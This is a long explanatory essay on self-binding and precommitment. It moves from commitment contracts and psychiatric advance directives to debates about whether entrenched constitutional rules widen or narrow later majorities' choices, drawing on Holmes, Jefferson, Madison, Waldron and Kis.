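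Her evidence about the clients' self-knowledge is less solid. Those who seemed more aware of their inconsistency were less likely to sign, and those who did sign chose larger penalties and defaulted less. But she measured awareness by asking clients how they would ideally spread ten imaginary restaurant vouchers over two years and how they would be tempted to spread them. She combined the answers with a separate test of their choices about money. The voucher answers and the money test were unrelated, which would be odd if both had captured the same weakness.

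John found that failure is common in other trials too, by comparing how many people took up a commitment with how many kept it.

| Binding | Took it up | Kept to it | Cost of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial bet on losing weight | everyone studied had bet | 20% won | the stake, $143 on average |
| Paying in advance for visits to a doctor about high blood pressure | about 14% | 34% went at least once | the price of the unused visits |
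| Promising to put a future tax refund into a locked account | 37% | 43% | $75 |
| Pledging never to miss the gym for 14 days running | 12% | 63% | the stake, $58 on average |
| Accepting pay that depended on passing an alcohol test | 49% when it cost nothing, 32% when it did | 63% | 30 to 60 rupees a day |
| Accepting half pay on days when data entry fell short of a chosen target | 36% | 97% | half the day's earnings |

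John points out that the data-entry workers faced large stakes and had chosen cautious targets. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Do You Know Your Future Self?* suggests that they were using the contract to stop themselves going home early. It also suggests that commitments may be better at maintaining a good habit than at creating one, though a single exceptional trial cannot establish that. The research network J-PAL (2021) reviewed twelve randomised evaluations of 21 commitment savings products and concluded that no single design suits everyone.

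### Does wanting a binding show self-knowledge?

Economists have often taken demand for commitment as a sign that people know their own weaknesses. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, tested this on 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Members could have $80 outright, or $80 only if they visited the gym at least 8, 12 or 16 times in the next four weeks. Someone who trusts herself should take the money outright, because the condition only adds a risk of losing it. Yet 64 per cent chose the 8-visit condition, 49 per cent the 12-visit condition and 32 per cent the 16-visit condition. Members randomly assigned to the 12-visit condition made about three and a half extra visits over the four weeks.

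The researchers then offered members contracts that paid $80 only if they visited fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times. Such a contract is no use to someone who struggles to exercise, but between 27 and 34 per cent of members chose one. In the version published in 2021, Carrera and colleagues report that about half of those who took a contract to exercise more also took one to exercise less. Some may have misjudged what the contracts were worth, and others may have felt that they ought to say yes. Demand for the contracts to exercise more fell when the researchers told members how often they had been going and that people at their gym tended to overestimate their attendance. On the usual reading, people who understood themselves better should have wanted these contracts more.

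The researchers fitted a model to the members' behaviour and estimated that the contracts left people who took them $8 to $19 worse off on average. Many missed the target and lost the money, while others put off going and then crowded their visits into the last days. A simple payment per visit, set to produce the same extra exercise, did much more good. The estimated losses depend on the model, and the researchers warn that results may differ for other contracts and habits. Members staked money they had just been promised, which may be why so many more of them signed than the smokers, who had to stake their own.

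### Consenting in advance to psychiatric treatment

Seneca, in *On Anger*, mentions people who had lost control of themselves in sickness and ordered that nobody obey them when they were ill. Psychiatric self-binding directives, sometimes called Ulysses contracts, put such orders in writing. A person with bipolar disorder writes down while she is well how her manic episodes begin, and consents to treatment she expects to refuse during one. Mania can feel wonderful while she empties her bank account, and she may have done most of the damage by the time she meets the ordinary legal test for compulsory treatment. The directive allows doctors to act sooner.

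In 2021 the ethicist Tania Gergel and her colleagues published a survey of people in Britain with bipolar disorder about such directives. Of the 565 who answered, 82 per cent were in favour, and about nine in ten of those said their main reason was that illness distorts their thinking. The 12 per cent who were against raised practical problems and human rights, and some said that their thinking when ill was valid too. Far fewer than 82 per cent might sign a directive, because the respondents had chosen to answer an online survey, and many people in the savings trials turned down a real offer to bind themselves.

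Few legal systems make these directives binding. The Netherlands has had a statute for them since 2008, now part of its law on compulsory mental health care. A court must authorise the treatment. Washington State lets a person make her directive irrevocable while she lacks the capacity to decide. Doctors must find that she lacks capacity before admitting her over her objection, and her consent covers at most fourteen days in hospital. In England and Wales a person can refuse treatment in advance, but her advance consent does not oblige anyone to treat her, and compulsory treatment follows separate rules.

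All of these laws have to address the question Pelc puts to his students: how do the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust? In Homer this is easy, because Ulysses had told them he would beg for release, and the danger was over once the ship had passed the Sirens. A nurse whose patient refuses an injection has less information. The refusal may be the symptom the patient predicted, or the patient may have learned since signing that the drug damages her kidneys.

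A test of mental capacity, which asks whether she can understand and weigh the decision, is one way to tell them apart. But she may well pass it at the start of a manic episode, which is when she wanted doctors to step in. The United Nations committee that monitors the convention on disability rights rejects the test and holds that the person should specify in the directive when it starts and stops. That respects her better, but somebody still has to decide whether the signs she listed have appeared. If the doctor who wants to treat her decides, she has little protection against a mistake. A judge is more independent, but a hearing takes time.

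Psychiatric directives have one advantage over Ulysses's rope and most savings contracts because, between episodes, the person can read her records, ask her family what happened, and rewrite or cancel the directive. Keeping the same directive through several episodes is better evidence of what she wants than Ulysses could give before he first encountered the Sirens. The case for these directives is weakest for a first directive and for an illness without clear periods of recovery.

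### From one person to a group

Some of these findings probably apply to groups. A parliament that sets the penalty for breaking its own budget rule has the same reasons as John's savers to pick a small one, and may be just as wrong about what penalty would make it comply. Popular support for a binding is also weak evidence that people need it, since many gym members accepted both contracts to go more often and contracts to go less often. Tocqueville noticed something similar in the United States, where people allowed almost complete freedom of speech but let town officials license plays. He attributed this to the theatre's unpopularity there, and remarked that communities, like individuals, give in to their main passions and guard carefully against tastes they do not have.

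But the trials bound only volunteers. Nearly three quarters of the people offered John's instalment contract turned it down, and so avoided its penalties. A rule that a majority adopts for a whole country also binds the people who voted against it, and the trials don't show how they would fare.

The individuals also had outsiders to rely on. A bank held the savers' money, a charity received their penalties, and a Dutch patient has a judge who does not share her illness. A state's judges and officials, however, are its own citizens and may be caught up in the same panic or enthusiasm as everyone else. When a later parliament objects to a rule, it may be acting on a passion that its predecessors foresaw, or it may simply disagree with them. There is no equivalent of a medical test to distinguish the two, and both sides will claim to be thinking clearly.

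## How could entrenched constitutional rules widen what later majorities can choose?

A constitutional rule binds even people born long after the vote. Its defenders usually treat this as a burden those people bear in return for protection, but the American political theorist Stephen Holmes thought some of these rules give them a power they would otherwise lack. In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988), he took as his motto Rousseau's remark that it is absurd for the will to chain itself for the future. He asked why a framework ratified two centuries earlier should have such power over Americans' lives.

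### From a crowd to a body that can decide

Holmes argues that people who want different things can act together only once they share a procedure for turning their wishes into one decision, such as a majority vote in an elected assembly. But if the losers of each vote can reopen the procedure, no vote settles anything, because some of them will always believe that another procedure would have served them better. As Kis restates the next step in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, founders must stop later generations from easily revising the procedure so that those generations can cooperate. Holmes joked that "without tying their own hands, the people will have no hands," a line quoted by Sánchez-Cuenca (1997) in *Institutional commitments and democracy*.

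This reason for binding applies even to a people whose members are all perfectly rational, because they still disagree and so need a settled procedure. Ulysses, by contrast, needed the rope because the song would overpower his judgment.

An invented example shows how an open procedure can fail. A council of 100 members has money for one building. Forty members rank the school first, the bridge second and the clinic third. Thirty-five prefer the bridge, then the clinic, then the school. The other twenty-five prefer the clinic, then the school, then the bridge. If the council votes between two of the buildings and then between the winner and the third, the result depends on which pair it votes on first.

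| Order of voting | First vote | Second vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| School against bridge, then the clinic | School, 65 to 35 | Clinic, 60 to 40 | Clinic |
| Bridge against clinic, then the school | Bridge, 75 to 25 | School, 65 to 35 | School |
| Clinic against school, then the bridge | Clinic, 60 to 40 | Bridge, 75 to 25 | Bridge |

Suppose that a simple majority can change the order of votes at any time, and that members foresee where each order leads. If the current order leads to the clinic, the 75 members who prefer the bridge vote for the order that produces it. The 65 members who prefer the school to the bridge then change the order again, and the 60 who prefer the clinic to the school change it back. The council can repeat this cycle indefinitely without building anything. If it cannot change the order until the end of the year, it builds one of the three, and every member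 may prefer even her last choice to building nothing.

The example also shows the argument's limits. If one building could beat each of the others in a straight vote, every order of voting would lead to it, and an open procedure would do no harm. Otherwise the council needs some fixed order, but whoever sets that order also decides which building wins.

Sánchez-Cuenca, a Spanish political scientist, calls rules of this kind constitutive. They have the form "X counts as Y". For example, the candidate with the most votes counts as the president. Such rules are like grammar, which nobody feels restricts her freedom to speak English. The value of these rules becomes obvious when they are unclear. In 1997 Ecuador's constitution was so ambiguous that for a couple of days the president, the vice-president and the president of Congress all claimed to be the lawful head of state. Monarchies ran the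 same risk whenever a king died. Holmes points out in *Can Constitutions Think?* that the old laws of succession stopped a king from freely choosing his heir. Powerful families upheld these laws because they helped to prevent bloodshed between reigns.

### Limits that make a government stronger

Holmes found the same pattern in Jean Bodin, the sixteenth-century French theorist of absolute monarchy. Bodin held that the king could rule as he pleased, but advised him to limit himself out of self-interest. According to St. John's review of Holmes's book *Passions and Constraint*, Bodin told the king to give up saving souls and punishing heretics because it only provoked rebellion. Bodin also defended the immunity of deputies to the Estates General, which let them complain about the king's officials without fear of punishment. Their complaints helped the king learn what his agents in the provinces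 were doing, which he could not easily have done by appointing more officials to watch them.

Holmes (1997), in *Passions and Constraint*, argued that limiting officials' arbitrary powers can make a modern state better able to mobilize resources for common purposes. For example, a state that can cancel its contracts at will has trouble finding lenders and trading partners, so it can do more once it has convincingly given up that power.

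However, a limit that strengthens a government gives later majorities more choice only if they control the government. Bodin's king would have used his extra strength to rule subjects who could not replace him, and Holmes himself writes that laws necessarily serve the strong.

Avoiding a subject can also strengthen a group. Holmes (1988) observed in *Gag Rules or The Politics of Omission* that old friends in Cambridge, Massachusetts, avoided the subject of Israel to stay friends. No group can discuss everything, and some subjects would take up all its attention or offend members whose cooperation it needs. A legislature that keeps such a subject off its agenda may find it easier to agree on other matters.

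The best-known American gag rule gives the idea little support. In 1836 the House of Representatives resolved to set aside petitions against slavery without considering them. According to Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment Encyclopedia, Northern Democrats supported this because they thought the petitions threatened the Union, which is close to Holmes's reasoning. But Jenkins and Stewart (2024), in *Causal Inference and American Political Development*, describe the rule as a partisan strategy for keeping slavery off the agenda, and Lehman and Phelps, in *Gag Rule*, conclude that the public outcry ultimately helped the antislavery cause. The rule also favored slaveholders, since slavery continued for as long as Congress refused to discuss it. Enslaved people had the most at stake and no say in the decision. The House could at least correct its mistake. John Quincy Adams, the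 former president, moved to strike the rule each time the House adopted its procedures for a new session, and in 1844 a majority agreed.

### Three kinds of entrenched rule

According to *Constitutions and Constitutionalism*, a constitution fixes the form of government, its limits and its goals. To judge what entrenchment does to later choice, it is more useful to sort rules by how they affect later generations. Enabling rules, such as those on elections and terms of office, are fixed rules that later decision-makers need in order to decide at all or to keep deciding. Correcting rights, such as free speech, the right to organize an opposition and the right to vote, let people discover that a decision was wrong and replace those who made it. Policy rules settle a question that a majority could otherwise have decided.

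One way to test whether an entrenched rule widens later majorities' choices is to ask whether a majority that disagreed with the drafters about everything would still need the rule to get its way. Such a majority would need elections on a date the government could not postpone. Holmes notes that *Federalist* No. 53, one of the essays that American founders wrote to defend the Constitution, describes fixed-calendar elections as the most important element of any constitution. If a government could postpone elections until it expected to win, a majority that wanted it gone might have no way to remove it. Holmes's claim is therefore convincing for the existence of a fixed term but much weaker for its length, because a five-year term lets people choose a government about as well as a four-year one.

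Rights that help people correct a majority's mistakes are less basic than lawmaking procedures, because a majority can pass laws without such rights. Sánchez-Cuenca notes that one can imagine a statute that violates basic rights, but not one made without any procedure for making statutes. Holmes argues in "Can Constitutions Think?" that powerful people hate to admit their own mistakes but are happy to expose other people's, so a good constitution gives the power to correct mistakes to someone other than those who make them. A majority that jails its critics can still do what it wants today, but it loses the people who might have told it that it was wrong or organized an alternative. These rights take away each majority's option of silencing its opponents and keep its other decisions open to revision.

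On this view, emergencies are a bad reason to suspend constitutional checks. Holmes was writing about the Bush administration's war on terror, when officials argued that they needed to free the government from such checks. If the checks existed only to protect suspects, the public might agree to give them up for safety. But if they exist to catch mistakes, a government needs them even more when it makes decisions quickly and in secret.

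However, nobody can define these rights precisely. Holmes himself observes that Americans today understand liberty differently from their ancestors of a hundred or two hundred years ago. Two citizens can both support entrenched free speech while disagreeing about whether a limit on campaign spending protects it or violates it. Entrenching the right leaves their disagreement unresolved and gives judges the last word on it, which Jeremy Waldron considers undemocratic.

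Policy rules fail the test, because a majority that disagrees with the policy does not need the rule. Sánchez-Cuenca imagines a devout government that writes a ban on Sunday shopping into the constitution, and another government that does the same with a ban on subsidies to state-owned companies. Both give up the power to change the rule, but only the second also limits its own conduct. The first wanted the ban anyway, and it restricts only shopkeepers and later governments. He calls the Sunday ban a sheer exercise of authority. He also objects to balanced-budget amendments and independent central banks, because they use democratic procedures to take economic decisions away from voters.

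Enabling rules are not always easy to distinguish from policy rules. Supporters of a constitutional debt limit could call it an enabling rule, because a parliament that inherits heavy debts has less money to spend on its own plans. But borrowing can also pay for a railway or a war of defence that leaves later parliaments with more choices. Whether the limit widens or narrows choice therefore depends on what governments would borrow for and how much, which are questions that majorities normally decide.

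### Three clauses

Article 79(3) of the 1949 German Basic Law forbids any amendment that affects the division of the country into states, the states' participation in making federal law, or the principles of Articles 1 and 20. Article 1 protects human dignity and makes basic rights binding on every branch of government. Article 20 declares Germany a democratic and social federal state in which all authority comes from the people, who exercise it through elections and other means.

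Most of what Germany's eternity clause protects would be useful even to a later majority that rejected the drafters' views. That majority would still need elections, and would still benefit from rights that protected it when it was a minority. The clause also leaves economic policy largely open. Article 15 permits the state to take land and industry into public ownership, so both socialists and free-marketeers can govern under the Basic Law.

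The protection of the states is harder to defend as an enabling rule, because Germans could govern themselves without a federation. It may also have served the states' own interests, since the state parliaments chose the members of the council that drafted the Basic Law and then ratified the text. A defender could use an argument that Holmes finds in Alexander Hamilton, who thought that elected state governments would warn the American people early of a federal power grab and lead the resistance. Federalism would then help people correct their government, though less directly than free speech does.

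Lawyers disagree about whether the clause is unamendable. Sánchez-Cuenca argues that parliament could first amend Article 79 and then change the provisions it had protected. German constitutional lawyers usually hold that the clause implicitly protects itself. Even if parliament cannot amend the clause, Article 146 allows the German people to adopt a new constitution.

The slave trade clause of the US Constitution was a policy rule with an expiry date. It barred Congress from prohibiting the import of slaves before 1808, and Article V protected it from amendment until then. Delegates from South Carolina and Georgia had warned that their states would not join the Union without such a guarantee. Defenders of the clause could therefore argue that this temporary policy rule made possible the Union and its permanent enabling rules, including the national power over foreign trade that Congress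 used to ban the imports from January 1, 1808.

The expiry date limited how long Congress was bound, but it did not help the people whom traders brought over in the meantime. South Carolina reopened its trade in 1803 and imported tens of thousands of captives before the ban, and no later vote could undo what happened to them. The Constitution counted three fifths of a state's slaves when allotting seats in the House, so the imports also gave the slaveholding states more power in later votes. The rule protecting the trade expired in 1808, but by then it had helped to shape the Congresses that would decide the future of slavery.

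In March 1861, after seven southern states had declared that they were leaving the Union, Congress approved the Corwin Amendment, which had no expiry date. It would have forbidden any future amendment that gave Congress the power to abolish or interfere with slavery inside a state. Only a few states ratified it before the Civil War made it pointless, and in 1865 the states instead ratified an amendment that abolished slavery.

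Most politicians in 1861, including Lincoln, believed that Congress already had no power over slavery inside the states. The Corwin Amendment would therefore have taken nothing from an ordinary majority and bound only a majority large enough to amend the Constitution. Even that majority could not lawfully have ended slavery nationwide without first repealing the amendment, and repeal would have raised the same dispute that lawyers have over Article 79.

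The amendment would also have damaged the other two kinds of rule. Almost four million enslaved people could not vote, and southern states punished people who spoke or wrote against slavery. Kis holds that a community governs itself only if it treats every member with equal concern and respect, and that otherwise it splits into a group that rules and a group that is ruled. By that standard, the Corwin Amendment would have helped slaveholders keep ruling the people they had enslaved, rather than protecting the choices of a self-governing people.

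### Whose procedure?

Holmes calls democracy's dependence on constitutional limits a paradox, not a contradiction. St. John thinks Holmes weakens his case by refusing to admit any real tension between democracy and those limits. Sánchez-Cuenca accepts much of Holmes's argument but points out that rules may be essential to an activity without needing to be especially hard to change. Since many different rules could make democracy possible, he asks why later majorities should not remain free to choose among them.

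Britain suggests that rules can protect future choice without being entrenched. Holmes notes that Britain protects the same basic liberties as well as the United States does, without any real equivalent of American federalism or judicial review. Parliament can rewrite election law by ordinary statute. During the Second World War it repeatedly postponed the general election by a year at a time, then held one in 1945. The American House also adopts its own procedures by majority vote, which is why John Quincy Adams could keep attacking the gag rule on antislavery petitions.

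Sánchez-Cuenca argues that political rules need protection because they create winners and losers. Chess rules don't, because players gain nothing by changing how the king moves. But some coalition would always do better under a different constitution, and if amending it were effortless, that coalition would keep trying to change it. Politics would then become a contest over the rules, with nothing left to compete for under them. Even Britain protects one such rule to a degree: the House of Commons can pass most bills over the objections of the House of Lords, but not a bill to extend the life of a parliament beyond five years.

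This answer is strongest for the rules that governments are most tempted to bend in their own favour, such as those on when elections happen and who may vote, and weaker for the rest. The British case also suggests that habit and competition between parties can provide much of the stability that entrenchment would, at least in a country that already has them. Holmes's argument establishes that a people needs stable procedures, and entrenchment is one way of getting them.

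But if rules favor some people over others, founders can choose rules that favor themselves. Madison told the Philadelphia Convention that people living in hardship might one day outnumber the comfortable and want a more equal distribution of wealth, and he offered the Senate as a safeguard. No clause of the Constitution forbade redistribution, but the founders could make it less likely by how they designed the legislature, just as the council's order of voting prevented two of the three buildings without mentioning either.

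Waldron would not call a fixed procedure precommitment, because it excludes no particular decision in advance. Kis replies that procedures differ in how likely they are to produce good decisions, and that people can judge this without agreeing on which decisions are good. Founders therefore have a reason to choose one procedure over another besides their own advantage. Kis's main example compares an elected assembly with government by referendum.

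The case for referendums draws on the jury theorem of the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If each voter is slightly more likely than not to choose the better of two options, and voters judge independently, a larger group is more likely to get it right. When each voter is right 51 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of 1,001 is right about 74 per cent of the time, and in a group of 10,001 about 98 per cent. But Kis argues that individual accuracy falls as the group grows. In an electorate of millions, one vote almost never decides the outcome, so few people have reason to study tax policy. Their mistakes may also lean the same way, for instance when the cost of public services is hard to see. If each voter's accuracy drops to 49 per cent, the majority in a group of 10,001 is wrong about 98 per cent of the time. Representatives have staff, time and votes that can make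 a difference, so Kis expects them to be better informed.

Kis's comparison helps to justify representative government in general, but many entrenched details have no such justification. Under Article V, no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. The small states insisted on equal votes in 1787. In the 1790 census, Virginia had about thirteen times as many people as Delaware, and California now has nearly seventy times as many as Wyoming. A general argument for elected assemblies gives no reason to prefer two senators per state to seats allocated by population.

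As Holmes's defenders can point out, founders often do not know whom a rule will favour decades later. The same ignorance would protect the council if its members had to fix the order of voting before they knew which buildings would come up. But the small states needed little foresight to know that equal votes would help them.

Kis thinks amendment is the better protection against self-serving founders, and that it should be difficult but never impossible for a broad and lasting coalition. He adds that people who lose under a procedure have good reason to think it treats them as less than equals if a better, feasible procedure would have prevented the decision they oppose. Californians who make that complaint about the Senate could not end equal representation there without the consent of Wyoming and every other state that would lose its equal vote.

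## Is a constitution self-binding, or one generation binding another?

Everyone who agreed to give each American state the same number of senators died long ago. Thomas Jefferson thought that was enough to end a rule's authority. In a letter to James Madison, written in Paris on 6 September 1789, he asked whether one generation has a right to bind another, and answered no.

### Do laws expire with their makers?

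Jefferson held that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and live off what it produces without owning it outright. If a man could make his land liable for any debt he liked, he argued, he could spend several generations' income from it in his own lifetime, and the land would in effect belong to the dead. Heirs usually do pay a dead man's debts, but Jefferson attributed this to laws that a society makes for its own convenience. No such law governs relations between successive generations, so he compared them to independent nations.

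Jefferson used a French table of deaths by age to work out how long a decision could last. Of all the adults alive on a given day, half would be dead within eighteen years and eight months, which he rounded up to nineteen years. By then most of the people who could have agreed to a law are gone. He concluded that every law and constitution expires at that point, and that enforcing it any longer is "an act of force, and not of right". He still supported some constitutional limits. He wanted France to write into its new constitution that neither the legislature nor the nation itself could take on a debt it could not repay in nineteen years. That rule would have restrained the people who adopted it and left their successors freer.

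The living can usually repeal a law they dislike, but Jefferson thought an expiry date would protect them much better. Unequal representation, factions, bribery and procedural checks all get in the way of repeal, whereas a law with an expiry date lapses unless somebody acts to keep it.

In his reply to Jefferson of 4 February 1790, Madison treated debts, constitutions and ordinary laws separately. He argued that the living inherit improvements as well as debts. If one generation borrows to repel a conquest, its descendants also benefit and can fairly help to repay the loan. In his view, passing on debts was fair as long as they did not exceed the benefits passed on with them, though he admitted that few national debts would meet even this standard.

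Madison's objections to expiring constitutions were practical, and he did not extend the argument about inherited benefits to them. A government that came up for renewal so often would lose the respect that age brings. Each renewal would breed factions, and if the country failed to agree in time, it would have no government at all. If ordinary laws expired too, he feared that most property rights would lapse every nineteen years and that property would lose value as each deadline approached.

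Much of this dispute is about what should happen when neither side can gather enough votes. Suppose procedural checks mean that any proposal needs 60 votes out of 100. A minority of 41 can then keep a law that stays in force until the legislature repeals it, or end a law that lapses unless the legislature renews it. Jefferson's expiry date is safer for laws that a country can do without for a while, such as wartime police powers. Madison's permanence is safer for courts, land titles and the rules for electing the legislature, because a gap in any of these would do more harm than an outdated version.

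Madison also relied on tacit assent, the idea that people accept an established law if they do not object to it. He thought this idea was indispensable, because majority rule itself rests on an agreement that people who come of age later have never expressly joined. Jefferson's scheme also depends on it, because a citizen who turns 21 the day after a vote has to obey the result for nineteen years.

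### A nation has no sober self

Political writers have often answered Jefferson by treating the nation as one long-lived person. Senator John Stockton, in 1871, called constitutions the chains that men put on in their sane moments, and the economist Friedrich Hayek described them as Peter sober binding Peter drunk. In 1979 Elster similarly suggested that elections might be the electorate's way of protecting itself against its own impulsiveness. He withdrew the suggestion in 2000, in a passage that Rothwell quotes, calling it a mistake and saying that no electorate had ever done anything of the kind.

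His main reason was that people and societies are divided in different ways. In a person, one part can plan for the long term and restrain the impulsive parts. A society consists of many people with different views, and no group has a built-in claim to speak for the general interest. "Society has neither an ego nor an id," he wrote. Constitution-makers who restrict later majorities are therefore usually binding other people.

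Elster also doubted that constitution-makers are especially calm or disinterested. Countries tend to write constitutions after a revolution, a defeat or a collapse, when passions run high and everyone involved has something to lose. In 1989, for example, Poland's Communists and the opposition movement Solidarity agreed to create a strong presidency. The Communists wanted it as a safeguard against Solidarity, and both sides expected it to go to the Communist leader, General Jaruzelski. He became president, but by the end of 1990 Solidarity's leader, Lech Wałęsa, held the office.

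This removes one argument for obeying the rules founders write, that the founders were the nation at a time when it was thinking clearly, but it doesn't show that the rules are bad.

### Waldron's objections

Jeremy Waldron developed this criticism furthest, in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). As Kis sets out his case, the comparison with Ulysses fails partly because Ulysses is one man, lucid when he gives the order and mad when he hears the song. Citizens who reject the founders' views are not mad, since people in any complex society disagree about justice in good faith, even when they think calmly.

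Suppose 70 per cent of a founding generation thought the state should support a church and wrote that view into the constitution, but only 40 per cent of their great-grandchildren agree. The present majority holds the same view as the other 30 per cent of the founders, whom nobody considered irrational. Only the number of people on each side has changed, and that is no reason to treat the founding majority's opinion as the nation's real one.

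Another difference is that Ulysses's crew had an exact order, which they could follow without any opinion of their own about the Sirens, while judges who apply a constitution have no such order. The US Constitution, for example, forbids "cruel and unusual punishments". In 1972 the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the death penalty, as the states then applied it, broke this rule, and in 1976 it approved new death penalty laws, although the wording had not changed. On Waldron's view, a people that entrenches such a phrase hands control of its decisions to judges, which Ulysses did not do with his crew.

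Waldron also thought that founders who entrench their principles are too sure of themselves and too suspicious of everyone else. They assume later majorities will prey on minorities. He preferred to assume that citizens can argue honestly about justice and the common good.

He accepted that whole societies sometimes panic, but thought a delay would deal with this and leave the majority in charge. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and a compulsory wait might well have changed the bill. However, Congress had set some of the act's surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, and in 2006 it made most of these permanent. Supporters could say that a calm majority had confirmed a hasty one, and critics could say that the majority was still afraid. A waiting period cannot settle which is right. It also does nothing about temptations that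 never pass, such as a governing party's interest in drawing electoral districts to suit itself.

### Can a binding be justified if nobody is mad?

Kis accepts both of the differences Waldron points to and shares his assumption that citizens and officials mean well. But he thinks the story of Ulysses is only one version of a more general arrangement. Someone has to make decisions that fit together, either over time or among many people, and some ways of making them are more likely to go wrong than others. A binding lets the better way prevail by giving power to someone else, while whoever gives the power away keeps some control over how it is used. For Ulysses, the source of error is madness and the means of control is exact orders, but Kis argues that both can be different for a political community.

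| | Ulysses | Citizens and their representatives | Legislature and constitutional court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the binding helps | The song will destroy his judgment | Voters deciding every law directly would have little reason to study the issues | Elections push members to go along with voters' mistakes about rights |
| Who receives the power | The crew | Elected members | Judges |
| How the giver keeps control | An exact order in advance | Dismissal at the next election | Amending the constitution, or passing a revised law |

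He answers the objection about disagreement by arguing that people can compare procedures without agreeing on outcomes, just as two people who disagree about a defendant's guilt can agree that a court should hear both sides. A citizen can therefore support a procedure even when she thinks its decision is wrong, and nobody has to call her irrational for disagreeing.

Kis's case for courts depends on the pressure that elections put on honest politicians. A party may believe that its voters are wrong about a minority's rights and still go along with them, because it thinks its rivals would do more harm in power. Kis thinks a community can live with occasional mistakes about ordinary policy. But a mistake that takes away a citizen's rights breaks the condition of equal treatment on which, for him, self-government depends. Judges do not face re-election, and a single person who could never swing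 an election can bring a case and have it argued in detail.

History gives only mixed support to this claim about judges. In 1857 the US Supreme Court held that Dred Scott, an enslaved man suing for his freedom, had no right to sue in federal court because Black Americans could not be citizens. It also struck down Congress's ban on slavery in the northern territories. In 1954 the same court ruled against racially segregated schools when Congress had failed to act. Kis himself says the question needs testing over long periods in many democracies. He shows that entrenched rights could be justified without treating later citizens as mad, but whether they are justified in a particular country depends on how its courts and legislature perform.

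### Control after the fact

Kis also argues that Waldron's objection about judges would apply equally to elected representatives, who are a tiny part of the population and follow their own judgment too. Rousseau concluded that a people which leaves lawmaking to an assembly has enslaved itself, but Waldron defends elected assemblies as a form of self-government.

Kis imagines a voter who supports a party because it promises a particular policy. After the election the party's members honestly change their minds, so her vote could only have made the policy less likely. Kis argues that she has lost something even though one vote almost never decides an election. To show this, he imagines a voting machine that secretly reverses ballots at random. It would treat every voter equally and change almost nobody's individual influence, yet voters would rightly feel insulted because it would ignore what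 they meant. Representative government also weakens the link between what voters intend and what happens, but it makes up for this by letting them remove their representatives afterwards. If that is enough for self-government, judges' use of their own judgment cannot be a decisive objection to courts.

Waldron's supporters can reply that some kinds of control are much stronger than others. A simple majority of voters can dismiss a government every few years. Reversing a constitutional court usually takes a much larger coalition. In the United States any thirteen states can block an amendment, and the thirteen smallest together have less than 5 per cent of the population. After the Supreme Court struck down the federal income tax in 1895, the tax's supporters needed eighteen years to overturn the decision by amendment.

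Still, a broad coalition can move quickly. In December 1970 the Court held that Congress could not lower the voting age for state elections, and by July 1971 the states had ratified an amendment that did so. Kis adds that legislatures can rewrite a law to meet the judges' objections. At least 35 American states did this with their death penalty laws after 1972. His comparison with representatives therefore works best where amendment is difficult but realistic and where courts are open to rewritten laws. It works poorly for an unamendable clause, because only later judges can correct a ruling on it.

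### Does it matter who chose the rule?

Some defenders of entrenched rights appeal to how people adopted them. The constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman, for example, distinguishes rare periods when citizens debate fundamental questions at length from ordinary politics, to which they pay little attention. He thinks rights adopted in those rare periods can legitimately restrain legislatures during ordinary politics.

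*A Twofold Account of the Democratic Status of Constitutional Rights* (González-Ricoy, 2013) examines Waldron's objection to arguments of this kind. A people could vote, after a model debate, to take the vote away from some citizens or to elect a president for life, but the vote would not make either decision democratic. Waldron concludes that the way a measure was adopted cannot make it democratic, whatever its subject. He would still let a people have a bill of rights if it wanted one, but would not count the bill as democratic merely because the people had chosen it.

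González-Ricoy thinks that Waldron is right about political rights, such as voting, a free press and freedom of assembly. Whether Belgium's electoral law is democratic depends on who can vote and how votes turn into seats, not on who wrote it. Postwar Japan is a clearer case, because American occupation officials drafted its constitution, yet its electoral law is democratic. But rights over reproduction, the environment, language or privacy have little to do with the form of government, so González-Ricoy argues that democratic adoption is the main thing that can make them democratic.

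He sets aside a third group, including schooling and freedom from arbitrary arrest, which some theorists regard as necessary for democracy and others do not. That leaves out many of the rights that people argue about most. The distinction still helps with Jefferson's question. An entrenched right to vote remains democratic after the people who adopted it die, because its democratic character never depended on who adopted it. The other rights owe their democratic character to a decision by particular people. If most of those people are dead and most of the living disagree, it is hard to see why the old vote should still count as a decision of the living. On this reasoning, González-Ricoy's defence of such rights weakens with time unless later voters confirm them.

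Rothwell argues that people can have commitments they did not choose. Some come from nature, such as the need to eat and to care for infants, and others come from the practices of their society. In one example, a man called Beet takes up farming instead of hunting, and his community can no longer move about as it did. His grandchildren would grow up with fields to tend whether or not they would have chosen them. People can carry out their commitments, break them or undo them, but they cannot choose whether to have any. So people bound by a constitution they never agreed to may still be committed to it.

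She readily grants that constitutions are undemocratic and thinks this is their purpose, since a check that never conflicted with power would barely restrain it. Their protections matter because a society falls apart if too many of its members leave, revolt or die. These protections belong in a constitution because they are important, and they would be just as important if unwritten.

Rothwell is right that everyone inherits obligations, but Jefferson denied that old laws bind people by right, not that they bind them in practice. She calls a choice "legitimate" when it serves a given end, and she says that the word carries no moral approval. In her sense, people could be committed to a hereditary monarchy as fully as to a bill of rights. Her argument about survival gives reasons only for rules that any lasting society needs, and she accepts that such rules are compatible with great evil.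 She also observes that the easiest way to learn what people want is to ask them, which is a reason to let the living revise what they inherit.

### When the makers and the subjects are different people

Without the idea of a single national self, a rule has to be defended to the people who live under it now. *Binding the Self* (2023), an article on Ulysses contracts between individuals, argues that an earlier decision has authority over a person only if it is a better expression of values she still holds than her present decision is. The same standard can apply between generations. A majority that believes in free speech but wants to silence one hated sect may find that the old rule expresses its values better than its latest vote does. But if a majority has thought about free speech and stopped valuing it, the founders' attachment to it is no reason to obey. The difficulty is that someone,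 in most countries a court, has to decide which kind of majority this is.

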